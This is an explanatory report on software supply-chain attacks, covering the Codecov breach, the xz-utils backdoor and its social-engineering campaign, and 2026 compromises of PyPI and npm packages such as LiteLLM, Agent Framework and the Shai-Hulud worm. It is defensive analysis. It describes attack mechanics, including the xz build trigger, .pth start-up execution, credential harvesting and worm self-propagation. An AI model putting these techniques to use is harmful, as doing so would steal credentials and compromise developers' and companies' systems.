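The Bash Uploader needed the test reports and, for private projects, a token for uploading them to Codecov, but it could also read every other secret in the job's environment variables. Because of this access, one leaked storage key led to breaches at many companies. The attacker collected GitHub tokens, used them to copy private code, and found more credentials in the code. Even companies that had used Codecov only for a minor project had to work out what each exposed secret gave access to.

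Red Hat avoided this in at least two places, according to Sampaio's bug report *codecov* (2021). Its internal build system couldn't connect to the internet, so the script couldn't have sent secrets out directly. The CI job for one of its components, cri-o, ran Codecov's tool but didn't give it any secrets. A job that uploads reports to Codecov can't block the internet completely, but it can allow connections only to approved addresses, which would have stopped the data from reaching the attacker's server. Rapid7 recommends restricting connections this way and giving each CI job its own credentials with only the permissions it needs.

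In a similar attack in July 2020, a hacker broke into Waydev, a service that analyses companies' Git activity, and stole its customers' access tokens, according to The Record's *Codecov discloses 2.5-month-long supply chain attack*. The hacker then used the tokens to enter those customers' systems, including those of the digital bank Dave. In January 2023, a security incident at the CI provider CircleCI led HashiCorp (2023) to replace several signing keys again, although it had found no unauthorised access to its own systems. Attackers have since stolen publishing credentials from CI machines and used them to release tampered packages.

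## Tampering by a trusted maintainer: xz-utils

The maintainer of xz-utils had shared his role with the attacker, who could therefore publish releases without stealing a credential. Lasse Collin had maintained the compression tools and their central library, liblzma, since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. In October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him patches, and by 2023 Tan was making the project's releases. Versions 5.6.0 (24 February 2024) and 5.6.1 (9 March 2024) contained a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in.

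### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Tan's first patch, which added a file of editor settings, to 29 October 2021. Cox thinks the patches of the following months look fine even in retrospect. Collin merged the first of them on 7 February 2022. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) quotes an Ars Technica report that Tan's account had also replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure variant in 2021, and that nobody noticed at the time.

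In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar complained on the xz mailing list that one of Tan's patches had still not been merged. Collin had already merged four others. In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for his slowness, wrote that his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

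The messages got harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote on 7 June. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens replied that he was sorry but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. On 29 June Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

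Cox thinks the complaining accounts were probably fakes. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, and their owners never returned to the list. Przymus and Durieux (2025) studied the project's full history in *Wolves in the Repository* and counted eight new people on the mailing list in this period. Six were active only then, but the study found no direct link between the accounts. The pressure may have mattered less than it seems in hindsight. Tan was already helping Collin privately by 19 May, and Collin raised the idea of a bigger role before the worst of the messages arrived.

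Tan then gained access in small steps:

| Date | What Tan gained |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Membership of the project's organisation on GitHub |
| November 2022 | A share of the address that receives bug reports |
| December 2022 | Direct merging of changes into the repository |
| March 2023 | Alerts from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service |
| During 2023 | Making and signing release archives |
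| January 2024 | Control of the project's web page, which moved to GitHub |

Tan could now add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Accounts differ on when Tan first published a release. Przymus and Durieux give December 2022, and Cox gives version 5.4.2, from March 2023. Collin (2024) explains in *XZ Utils backdoor* that he and Tan each signed their own archives. Collin reported in a later review that he had made the 5.4.2 archive himself, although Tan had signed the matching Git tag. Tan's archives start with 5.2.12 and 5.4.3. Collin has checked all of those before 5.6.0 and found nothing malicious.

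Collin kept sole control of his website and Git server. In March 2024, when the backdoor was already in circulation, he proposed listing Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel.

### A payload in the repository, a trigger in the archive

The backdoor depended on an ordinary difference between xz's repository and its release archives. Like many older Unix programs, xz uses Autoconf to adapt its build to each machine. Autoconf reads programmers' instructions, including small library files whose names end in ".m4", and generates a long script called `configure`. Projects usually leave the script and its library files out of the repository but include them in the release archive, so that people can compile the program without Autoconf.

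Cox (2024), in *The xz attack shell script*, takes the chain apart line by line. In outline, it worked like this:

1. On 23 February 2024 Tan committed some new test files to the repository. A compression library needs damaged and peculiar files to test itself on, and a note in the folder, older than Tan's involvement, explained that people had made many of them by hand, so there was no source code for them. Two of the new files contained scrambled scripts and the compiled backdoor.
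2. The next day Tan made the 5.6.0 archive and included an altered copy of `build-to-host.m4`, a standard file from Gnulib, a collection of code that many projects share. The xz repository did not contain this file.
3. When somebody ran `configure`, the altered code searched for one of the test files, unscrambled it and ran the script inside.
4. That script unpacked a longer one from the other test file. The longer script stopped unless it was on 64-bit x86 Linux, with the usual GNU compiler and linker, in the middle of building a package in the Debian or RPM format. RPM is the format that Red Hat and Fedora use. If everything matched, the script edited the build instructions.
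5. During compilation, the edited instructions unpacked the backdoor and linked it into liblzma.

Each Linux distribution's build servers assembled the backdoor from parts that Tan had supplied. A developer who compiled the same archive outside a packaging system got a clean library. Andres Freund, who discovered the attack, suspected that Tan wanted to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

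A bug was a major reason for the 5.6.1 release. In early March, Valgrind, a tool that finds memory mistakes, began reporting errors in liblzma on Red Hat's distributions. Tan committed a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection, and then put the real fix in new versions of the two test files, claiming that the originals contained random data that nobody could reproduce. Version 5.6.1 could also pick up further scripts from any test files added later, so Tan would not have needed to invent reasons for replacing existing ones.

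### From a compression library to the login server

The target was sshd, the part of OpenSSH that accepts remote logins. OpenSSH itself doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify sshd to notify systemd, the program that manages a machine's services, when sshd has started. The modified sshd loads a library called libsystemd, which at the time loaded liblzma. Code in liblzma could then alter anything else in sshd.

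The backdoor had to act before Linux locked the table of addresses that a program uses to find library functions. Linux fills in this table when the program starts, then locks it so that an attacker can't change the addresses. But a library can use a feature called "indirect functions" to run a little of its own code before the lock, normally to choose the fastest version of a function for the processor. Patches from an account named Hans Jansen had added this feature to xz in June 2023. The backdoor used it to replace the address of `RSA_public_decrypt`, which sshd calls when it checks a login key, with the address of its own function.

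From then on, the backdoor examined the key that each connecting client offered. If the key had been prepared using the attacker's private key, the server ran the command that came with it, before any login. The backdoor appears to have passed all other requests on for normal checking. Securelist's *XZ backdoor story*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, concludes that the attackers most likely wanted access that nobody else could use. Unlike SUNBURST, this backdoor waited for incoming connections and made none of its own.

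### Half a second

Freund develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft. He had seen the Valgrind errors, and he noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time on machines running Debian's unstable version. He timed a failed login at about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. The backdoor was using the extra half second to search sshd's internal tables for the functions it needed.

Freund first thought that someone had compromised Debian's package, but then he found the altered file in the project's own archive. He warned Debian and a private list for distributors on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day. In his message, which Delalande (2024) quotes in full in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he pointed out that he was not a security researcher.

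Tan had been pushing hard for distributions to adopt the new versions, emailing a Fedora packager from 27 February. Hans Jansen reappeared on 25 March to ask Debian for 5.6.1, with support from more unknown accounts, and Tan asked Ubuntu for it three days later. A change to systemd may have made this urgent. On 29 February a developer had proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically, and the project accepted this on 5 March. Once distributions adopted the change, the route into sshd would have closed.

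Cox's timeline and Przymus and Durieux's study show how far the tampered versions got:

| Distribution | Tampered versions | Did its sshd load liblzma? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 5.6.0 from 26 February, 5.6.1 from 27 March | Yes |
| Debian testing | 5.6.0 from 5 March | Yes |
| Debian stable | None | Yes |
| Fedora Rawhide and Fedora 40 beta | Yes, as Red Hat announced on 29 March | Yes |
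| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | None | Yes |
| Ubuntu | Tan requested 5.6.1 on 28 March | Yes |
| Arch Linux | 5.6.1, which it began building from Git on 28 March | No |
| Gentoo | 5.6.0 | No |

Other distributions had also adopted the new versions, but Freund wrote that few had done so widely, and mostly in pre-release versions. Arch and Gentoo users received the tampered source, but the backdoor did not work on their systems because neither distribution modifies sshd in the way the attack required.

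Debian reverted to the older code on 28 March, 33 days after Tan published 5.6.0. Two days later it stopped its build machines and began rebuilding them from the stable version, because they might have run the tampered library. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. They suggest that Tan chose the timing to target Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, which came out on 30 April. Collin had a first statement online by 30 March, when Solar Designer (2024) copied it to the security list where Freund had posted. Collin published clean releases on 29 May.

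### Would building from the repository have stopped it?

*Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a paper on catching backdoors, distinguishes malicious commits from tampering with release packages, the method used against the file-transfer servers vsFTPd and ProFTPD. The xz attack needed both, because its payload was in Git but its trigger was only in the release archive. Removing either would have stopped the attack.

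A week after the discovery, developers from several distributions argued over which remedy to adopt. In *New supply-chain security tool*, the developer kpcyrd (2024) proposed that Debian no longer accept as source code any files that Autoconf and its companion tools had already processed. Packages would start from the repository's contents, so a future attacker like Jia Tan would have to commit the backdoor to Git "for everybody to see".

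Adrian Bunk (2024) replied in the same thread that Debian had regenerated those files when it built the tampered packages, and the backdoor had still got through. The altered `build-to-host.m4` was a source file, in the form a programmer would edit. He attached a copy and asked whether kpcyrd could find the malicious part without looking up the answer.

kpcyrd's remedy would have worked against this attack. Collin confirms that the trigger was never in the repository and that the test files are harmless without it, so a distribution that built from Git would have shipped a library without the backdoor. GitHub also automatically generates a source archive from the repository for each release. These archives were available beside the tampered one, and Freund believed that they lacked the malicious line.

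But Bunk is right that regenerating the files would not have been enough. Regeneration produces a new `configure` script from the .m4 files, and the attacker had altered one of them, so the new script would have been compromised too. Tan had also raised the file's serial number from 3 to 30, which made it look newer than the original and might have kept some tools from replacing it. Distributors would have had to delete everything in the archive that wasn't in Git and then regenerate what was missing. Simon McVittie (2024), also in the thread, thought it fair to ask whether Debian should delete generated files, though its traditional advice was to preserve the build files that a project supplies. He saw no need for archive and repository to be identical. Archives often leave out things like CI settings, which gives packagers less to review.

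It is much less certain that anyone would have noticed the trigger if it had been in Git. The malicious test files sat in the public repository for nearly five weeks, and no one questioned them. Przymus and Durieux count 19 active developers on the project in the last months before the discovery. Cox, who analyzed the altered file, calls its changes "fairly plausible".

Another piece of sabotage, which Tan did commit to Git, provides better evidence. In late February, Tan added a single full stop at the start of a line in one of xz's build files. It broke the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do, so xz would have been built without that protection. The change was public and in readable text, and according to Cox the commit record names Collin as the person who applied it. It stayed there until after Freund's warning.

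Still, Tan had been able to commit directly for more than a year and kept the trigger out of Git, presumably because committing it was riskier. xz's repository had no use for `build-to-host.m4`, so a commit adding the file might have prompted a question. Building from the repository removes a good hiding place, but it wouldn't stop a maintainer who was prepared to hide the trigger in a commit, and an attacker who knew that distributions did this would have planned for it.

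Comparing the archive with something trustworthy looks more promising than asking people to read it. Collin had done this for an earlier release, 5.4.5, after he noticed that Tan's archive recorded the wrong file owners and permissions and Tan wouldn't admit to the simple mistake that would have explained it. Collin compared the contents with an archive he had made himself, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 should have revealed the altered file, if his machine had the same version of the original. Another developer, Collin Funk (2024), compared the file with Gnulib's copy within a day of Freund's post and got a list of every line Tan had changed.

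Bunk also favoured automatic comparison. At the time, Debian preferred archives signed by the project, as Tan's were. Bunk wrote that a real improvement would be to verify reliably that an archive matches a particular commit and signed tag. He thought writing the program would be trivial compared with deciding where Debian should store the information. The check would also have to allow for files that projects legitimately add to their archives, or projects would have to stop adding them.

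### Warning signs

Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 commits, 2,944 events on GitHub and 307 mailing-list messages. Only eight of the commits were malicious, all from 2024. Most of the lines Tan changed over nearly two and a half years were documentation and translations, which earn a contributor credit without attracting close review. Tan apparently produced some of this with grammar checkers and automatic translation. Large language models would make such a record easier to build. Przymus and Durieux propose crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that no contributor earns trust from them.

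The study also found that Tan gradually took over most of Collin's jobs. Tan answered users' questions and announced releases. When the project moved to GitHub, Tan's email address replaced Collin's in the form for reporting problems, and the contact changed in a similar way when the website moved. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that a keen volunteer who wanted to help an overworked maintainer might have done the same.

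Collin's commit-by-commit review supports them. He dates the first commit that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024. His notes on the previous year read like any code review, with typos, clumsy loops and a few arguments in which he eventually gave in. Someone who read all of Tan's xz code before 2024 would have found nothing clearly malicious. The indirect functions from June 2023 are the doubtful case. The backdoor later relied on them to run, but they also made the code slightly faster, and nobody has established whether Hans Jansen was part of the plot.

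*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) tried to measure signs of the attack. It built a network linking authors to the files they changed, and found that Tan's influence over the repository was high and peaked around the time of the malicious commits. That isn't very surprising, since Tan was running most of the project by then. A more useful observation may be that the complaining accounts strongly backed one contributor but had almost nothing to do with the code, though the study had only a few messages from them.

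*Beneath the Mask* (2025) reported that nobody had yet tried to detect this kind of behaviour automatically in other projects. Attackers like Tan are so rare that any such detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one contributor in 100,000 is an attacker, and that a detector catches every attacker but also flags 1% of honest contributors. It would flag about 1,000 honest contributors for each attacker, and a volunteer project couldn't investigate even a small fraction of that many. Reading the suspects' code might not show which of them are attackers either. Participants in an industry meeting, *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), noted that intent can only be inferred from what a commit does, and that an accidental bug can do the same damage.

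### Who was behind it

In the weeks after the discovery, investigators published nothing that identified Jia Tan. The Linux news site LWN called the name a probable alias for a "person or persons unknown". Freund considered whether someone had taken over an honest developer's computer, but thought this less likely because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several lists over weeks.

Many people looked for clues to Tan's location in the time zones that Git records with each commit. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 of Tan's commits at eight hours ahead of universal time, which matches China, the Philippines and part of Siberia, among other places. Another 14 were at two or three hours ahead, and some people took these to mean that Tan was really in eastern Europe or the Middle East and had occasionally forgotten to disguise the time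 zone. Two days later Colomar withdrew the clue as a "red herring". The commits at two hours ahead were changes that Tan had copied from Collin, along with Collin's timestamps. Collin adds that the two of them sometimes recorded a commit under the other's name by agreement.

The remaining commits don't settle it, because Git takes the time zone from the author's computer settings, which the author can change. Securelist describes the three identities that pressed Collin in 2022 as apparently Singaporean, Indian and German, but whoever invented them could have chosen names that suggested any nationality.

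The length of the operation, its supporting accounts and the quality of the code led many observers to suspect a government. A state could have paid for such work, and a backdoor that only one key could open would suit a spy agency. But it would also suit a criminal who wanted to sell access to servers, and one skilled person could have run all the accounts.

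## How a tampered package spreads through a registry

An attacker who steals a publishing credential for a package registry can release a tampered version the same day, whereas the xz attacker spent more than a year earning the right to publish releases. Automated builds may install the tampered version within minutes. Registries can also remove a bad release quickly, so the damage depends largely on how many machines download it first and what the malware finds on them.

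### Estimating the number of downloads

A rough estimate needs three numbers:

expected exposures = downloads per hour × exposure window in hours × share of downloads that take the newest version

An exposure here means one download of the tampered version.

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two tampered versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026), PyPI quarantined the first after 31 minutes. The attacker uploaded the second two minutes later, and PyPI removed it after about eight minutes. The package normally had about 6,900 downloads a day, or 287 an hour. If every download in those 39 minutes took the newest version, the total would be:

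287 × 39/60 × 1 ≈ 187

TechRadar's figure of about 150 matches the first version's 31 minutes alone. The article also claims that hundreds of thousands of developers rely on the package daily, but this looks like a misreading of its almost 200,000 monthly downloads.

LiteLLM, a far more popular package, is open-source Python software that gives programs a single way to call more than 100 language-model services, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Many companies also run it as a gateway, a server that passes requests from their programs to AI providers. On 21 October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* puts the package's downloads at about 23 million a week. That averages roughly 137,000 an hour, or about 237,000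 over the 104 minutes that the malicious version was available.

LiteLLM's window was less than three times as long as Agent Framework's, but its hourly downloads were almost 500 times higher. Popularity therefore explains most of the difference between the two results.

Both results are upper limits because they assume that every download takes the newest version. Many builds pin an older version, and some organisations wait before adopting new releases. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company, runs a service that delays new PyPI packages by three days. The company claims that none of the service's users suffered harm from the October release, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026).

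The security company Wiz found about 49,000 downloads of LiteLLM version 1.107.0 in ClickPy, a public database of PyPI downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). That is about 21% of the ceiling. If the same share applied to Agent Framework, its tampered release would have been downloaded about 40 times, though the two packages may have quite different users. The 21% is rough because the ceiling is calculated from a weekly average, while downloads vary by hour and by day. In a very busy hour, the true number could exceed the ceiling.

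Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of victims. A company whose CI jobs start on clean machines may download the same package hundreds of times a day. Mirrors copy new releases without running them, and security companies download them for analysis. Some machines that install the package hold no credentials worth stealing.

Other errors make the count too low. A company's package cache may download a release once and then serve it to hundreds of machines. The PyPI figures also leave out LiteLLM's Docker images. Four image tags, including "latest", delivered the malicious version from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC, almost an hour longer than PyPI did.

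### Code that runs before anyone uses the package

A tampered package is more dangerous if its code runs automatically. On 8 October 2026 an attacker used an installation script in tensorlake, the npm package for a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) points out that the isolation didn't help, because developers install the package on their own computers and CI machines, outside those environments.

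Most PyPI packages come in a format called a wheel, which has no installation script. Installing a wheel mainly means copying its files into place. The attackers behind the LiteLLM and Agent Framework releases therefore used ".pth" files, which Python reads from its package folder each time it starts. These files normally list extra folders where Python should look for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". A package can use such a line to run code whenever a Python program starts in that environment, even if the program doesn't use the package.

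This makes an infected machine awkward to inspect. The pip installer is a Python program, so an administrator who runs it to check which version is installed also runs the malware. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* repeats LiteLLM's advice to delete the malicious files from the command shell first, without starting Python.

Normal use doesn't reveal the problem either. The tampered Agent Framework releases still installed Microsoft's genuine core package, so programs that used the framework worked as before. In the second release, the attacker made the change harder to spot by restoring a file that the first release had altered and moving the start-up code to a new file.

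Meanwhile the malware searched for credentials. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes how it collected environment variables whose names contained words such as TOKEN and SECRET. It read the environments of up to 300 other running processes and copied credential files belonging to Git, Docker, Hugging Face, npm and other tools. It also requested new access tokens for the machine from cloud services. The security company StepSecurity, which analysed the code, had no confirmation that any service issued one. If one did, the attacker might still have a working token after the owner replaced every stored password.

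Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker gained access to publish Agent Framework. PyPI's first quarantine removed a file but did not revoke that access, so the attacker was able to upload again.

### When one tampered package produces others

Some of the machines that install a package belong to people who publish packages of their own. If the malware finds a publishing credential there, it can release tampered versions of those packages too, and each of them can reach more publishers. The expected growth is:

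new tampered packages per old one = installs × share of installs that expose a publishing credential × packages that each credential opens

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 200 machines install a tampered package in the two hours before its removal, 2% of them hold a publishing credential, and each credential gives access to three other packages. The attacker can then compromise 200 × 0.02 × 3 = 12 new packages. If each of those spreads equally well, the next generation has 144 packages and the one after that 1,728.

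Removing packages sooner has a large effect because the saving applies to every generation:

| Exposure window | Installs per package | New packages per old one | Packages in the third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 200 | 12 | 1,728 |
| 1 hour | 100 | 6 | 216 |
| 30 minutes | 50 | 3 | 27 |
| 10 minutes | about 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | about 8 | 0.5 | about 0.1 |

Halving the window from two hours to one cuts the third generation to an eighth of its size. At ten minutes, each tampered package leads to one more on average, and the outbreak stops growing. With a shorter window, it dies out. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infectious diseases, whose outbreaks shrink once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

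Real outbreaks are less regular. The later packages may be much more or less popular than the original. Several victims may hold credentials for the same packages, so the malware runs out of new packages to infect. Registries can also search new uploads for malicious code they already recognise, which should shorten the time that later infected packages stay available.

Averages are misleading here too, because a few accounts can change far more than others. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gives an example from GhostAction, a campaign that adds credential-stealing CI jobs to GitHub repositories. On 8 October 2026, two accounts added such a job to hundreds of repositories they had permission to modify. One of the repositories belonged to Uber, and the owner of the account that modified it had originally written the project and could still change it. Some of the other repositories had been inactive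 for a decade, so the attacker probably went through everything the accounts could modify without picking targets.

The malicious job also searched each repository's full history, so it could find credentials that developers had deleted from the current files years earlier. By the time of the report, the security company Socket had seen no tampered packages from this campaign on PyPI or crates.io, the Rust registry. Many repositories don't produce packages, so hundreds of repositories don't necessarily produce hundreds of packages. Still, an attacker who took over two accounts like these could do far more damage than the average of three packages per credential suggests.

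To see why, suppose that 99 of every 100 publishing credentials can each publish one package and the last can publish 201. The average is still three. In the two-hour example, the malware finds four credentials per tampered package. About 96% of the time, all four are ordinary and the malware spreads to four more packages. The other 4% of the time, at least one is powerful, and the malware can tamper with more than 200 packages at once. An outbreak might stay small for several generations and then expand suddenly, with little warning to the registry's operators.

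### Shai-Hulud

The best-known malware of this kind is Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals credentials from developers and CI machines and uses them to publish more infected packages. It first appeared on npm in 2025 and has returned several times since in altered forms.

In May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a wave of attacks that they named "Mini Shai-Hulud". LiteLLM (2026), which checked whether its own software was affected, reports malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, the French AI company Mistral's library for calling its models. Mistral had never released the malicious version, 2.4.6. LiteLLM's *Security Update* attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group that researchers also link to LiteLLM's breach in March.

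Another wave followed in the summer. On 4 August, Underhill (2026) reported in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* that malware had spread from one compromised GitHub account across hundreds of packages.

These counts show how far the malware got into the registries, but not how many machines installed it. A wave of 170 obscure packages might reach fewer people than one popular package. Researchers also don't necessarily know that the same people ran every wave, because they group attacks partly by similar code, which other criminals can copy. Socket, for instance, noted that the tensorlake release also resembled ChainDrop, a separate campaign that used stolen publishing credentials on npm.

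The tensorlake outbreak ended early. Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication, and npm then removed it. The package usually had about 12,000 downloads a week, or 71 an hour, which implies at most about 13 downloads in that time. With the invented 2% and three packages from the earlier example, 13 installs would produce 0.8 new packages on average, just below the threshold for growth. LiteLLM's 49,000 downloads in October would produce 2,940 under the same assumptions. However, the published descriptions of the LiteLLM malware mention theft and remote control but no automatic republishing.

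After installation, the tensorlake malware collected npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of AI coding tools. It then looked up which packages the victim's account could publish and tried to release infected versions of them. It could read the address of its operators' server from a small program on the Ethereum blockchain, so the operators could change the address without publishing another package.

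Mishcon de Reya describes a "hostage token". The malware kept checking a stolen GitHub token, and if the owner revoked it, the malware could under some circumstances delete everything in the user's home directory. Victims of credential theft normally want to revoke their tokens immediately, but researchers advised removing the malware first, which gave the attackers more time to use the tokens.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

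LiteLLM's first breach began with Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known weaknesses, which many projects run automatically in CI. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts on 19 March 2026 to publish a malicious version of Trivy on GitHub and in Docker registries. The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs the scanner in GitHub's CI service. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers made existing Git tags point to the malicious release, so choosing an old version by its tag gave little protection.

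JFrog found that LiteLLM's scanning script didn't pin Trivy to a version, so it always installed the latest one. The tampered scanner then stole credentials from LiteLLM's CI system, including those the attackers needed to publish on PyPI. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* name a shared CI environment as one of three major contributing factors. Like Codecov's script, the scanner could read secrets it didn't need.

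Five days later, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing the code on GitHub or using LiteLLM's release process. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded a particular file from the package. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that 1.82.8 also had a .pth file, which ran the malware whenever Python started.

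Both versions searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM didn't own. On Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across groups of servers, the malware tried to spread to every server in the group. It could also install a backdoor that kept checking for more programs to run.

A bug in the .pth file revealed the attack. The malware started a new Python process, which read the same .pth file and started another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, who traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Like the person who found the xz-utils backdoor, he had been investigating a performance problem. The October release, which had no connection to this bug, included a check to prevent the malware from running twice.

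PyPI quarantined the tampered March versions of LiteLLM after about 40 minutes. Trend Micro reports that LiteLLM was being downloaded 3.4 million times a day, so at that rate the tampered versions were downloaded at most about 94,000 times before the quarantine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) still asked people to check any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. PyPI had deleted the files by the end of that period.

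Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image pinned its packages to fixed versions. Developers who had not chosen LiteLLM could still receive the tampered release through another package, such as an AI agent framework, if that package accepted any recent version of LiteLLM. According to an advisory on Openwall (2026), everyone who had installed and run the tampered software should assume that the attackers had copied any credentials it could read.

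In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. The similarity of these figures is weak confirmation if both companies studied the same data.

It is also unclear how many of these organisations had installed LiteLLM, because the tampered Trivy scanner ran in other companies' CI systems too and could have stolen their credentials directly. The full title of The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* attributes the exposure of thousands of organisations to Trivy. The Ukrainian news site 24tv's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) reports that the data also covered 434,000 CI pipelines. That would average about 170 per organisation, so the count may include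 repeated runs of the same pipeline. The figure of 2,500 organisations is probably best understood as an estimate for the whole Trivy and LiteLLM campaign. A company's presence in the archive doesn't prove that anyone entered its systems.

Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, found that some of the stolen keys still worked in August, nearly five months after the theft, even though affected organisations had publicly claimed to have replaced theirs.

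### LiteLLM in October 2026

The March breach seems to have driven few users away from LiteLLM. ITPro reported more than 95 million downloads a month at the time, and Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* gives 92 million seven months later.

LiteLLM had meanwhile made its release process much stricter. It published from a private repository, signed its Docker images and had PyPI accept releases from its pipeline without a stored password. According to IT-Administrator, only one account, tied to a particular laptop in LiteLLM's office, could publish. These measures would have made it hard to repeat the March attack, in which a stolen credential was enough to upload files directly, but in October the attacker took over the pipeline instead.

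LiteLLM published its root-cause analysis on 23 October. The Vanguard USA summarises how the attacker got in, and IT-Administrator describes the release itself. Put together, the attack went as follows:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a settings file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a running copy of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental product. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
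2. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The platform used the token to propose code changes, a task that needs few permissions. But the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of all its repositories.
3. The attacker added CI jobs that copied secrets, and obtained similar tokens belonging to two more engineers.
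4. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule because it wanted to deliver bug fixes to customers more often. For a time, any two engineers could start and approve a release between them.
5. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection on the code and replace the release instructions. The new instructions fetched the source from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm. The real one is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen.
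6. The attacker started the release and approved it with a second engineer's account.
7. LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version.
8. With the third account, the attacker deleted the records of the pipeline's runs, which left investigators with less evidence.

The approval rule was meant to make two people agree to each release, but it only checked for two accounts, and the attacker had three. The strict rule might have stopped the release, because the attacker would also have needed the laptop or a way around the restriction. But an attacker with full control of the repositories had other options, and LiteLLM had already shown that it could loosen the rule.

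Many early reports give a different explanation of how the attacker obtained the tokens. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected they came from the logs of one of its internal servers, where Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, could sometimes leave them. LiteLLM has since acknowledged that parts of its early account were wrong or incomplete, and treats the analysis of 23 October as definitive.

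The attacker deleted the pipeline's records, but Socket found a clue in the build record for LiteLLM's container image. It listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the correct repository name by one hyphen. The image's signature was valid, as SolarWinds' had been, but anyone who compared the two names with a program, or noticed the hyphen by eye, could have rejected the image.

Comparing the package with the official source code also revealed the tampering. GMO Flatt Security found three files in the PyPI release that were missing from the code tagged as version 1.107.0 on GitHub. Two of them made Python run the credential stealer and a second program at start-up. The second program checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of further code to download. That file was empty when Socket looked at it on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address later.

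Several security companies spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI for another 98 minutes. If the 49,000 downloads were evenly spread, about 46,000 of them came after those companies had spotted it. Some of that delay was unavoidable, since somebody had to confirm that the code was malicious before removing a package with 23 million weekly downloads. Faster confirmation would have helped far more people than slightly earlier detection.

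A gateway was a useful target because companies that use LiteLLM as one often keep the access keys for all their AI providers in its database, and the malware tried to copy those keys. In an analysis quoted by Tech Trenches, LiteLLM concluded that the attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens", the keys that let a program run models at a provider's data centre. The malware also looked for login files for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. Socket cautioned that its analysis showed what the code tried to steal but didn't establish whether the theft succeeded on any particular server.

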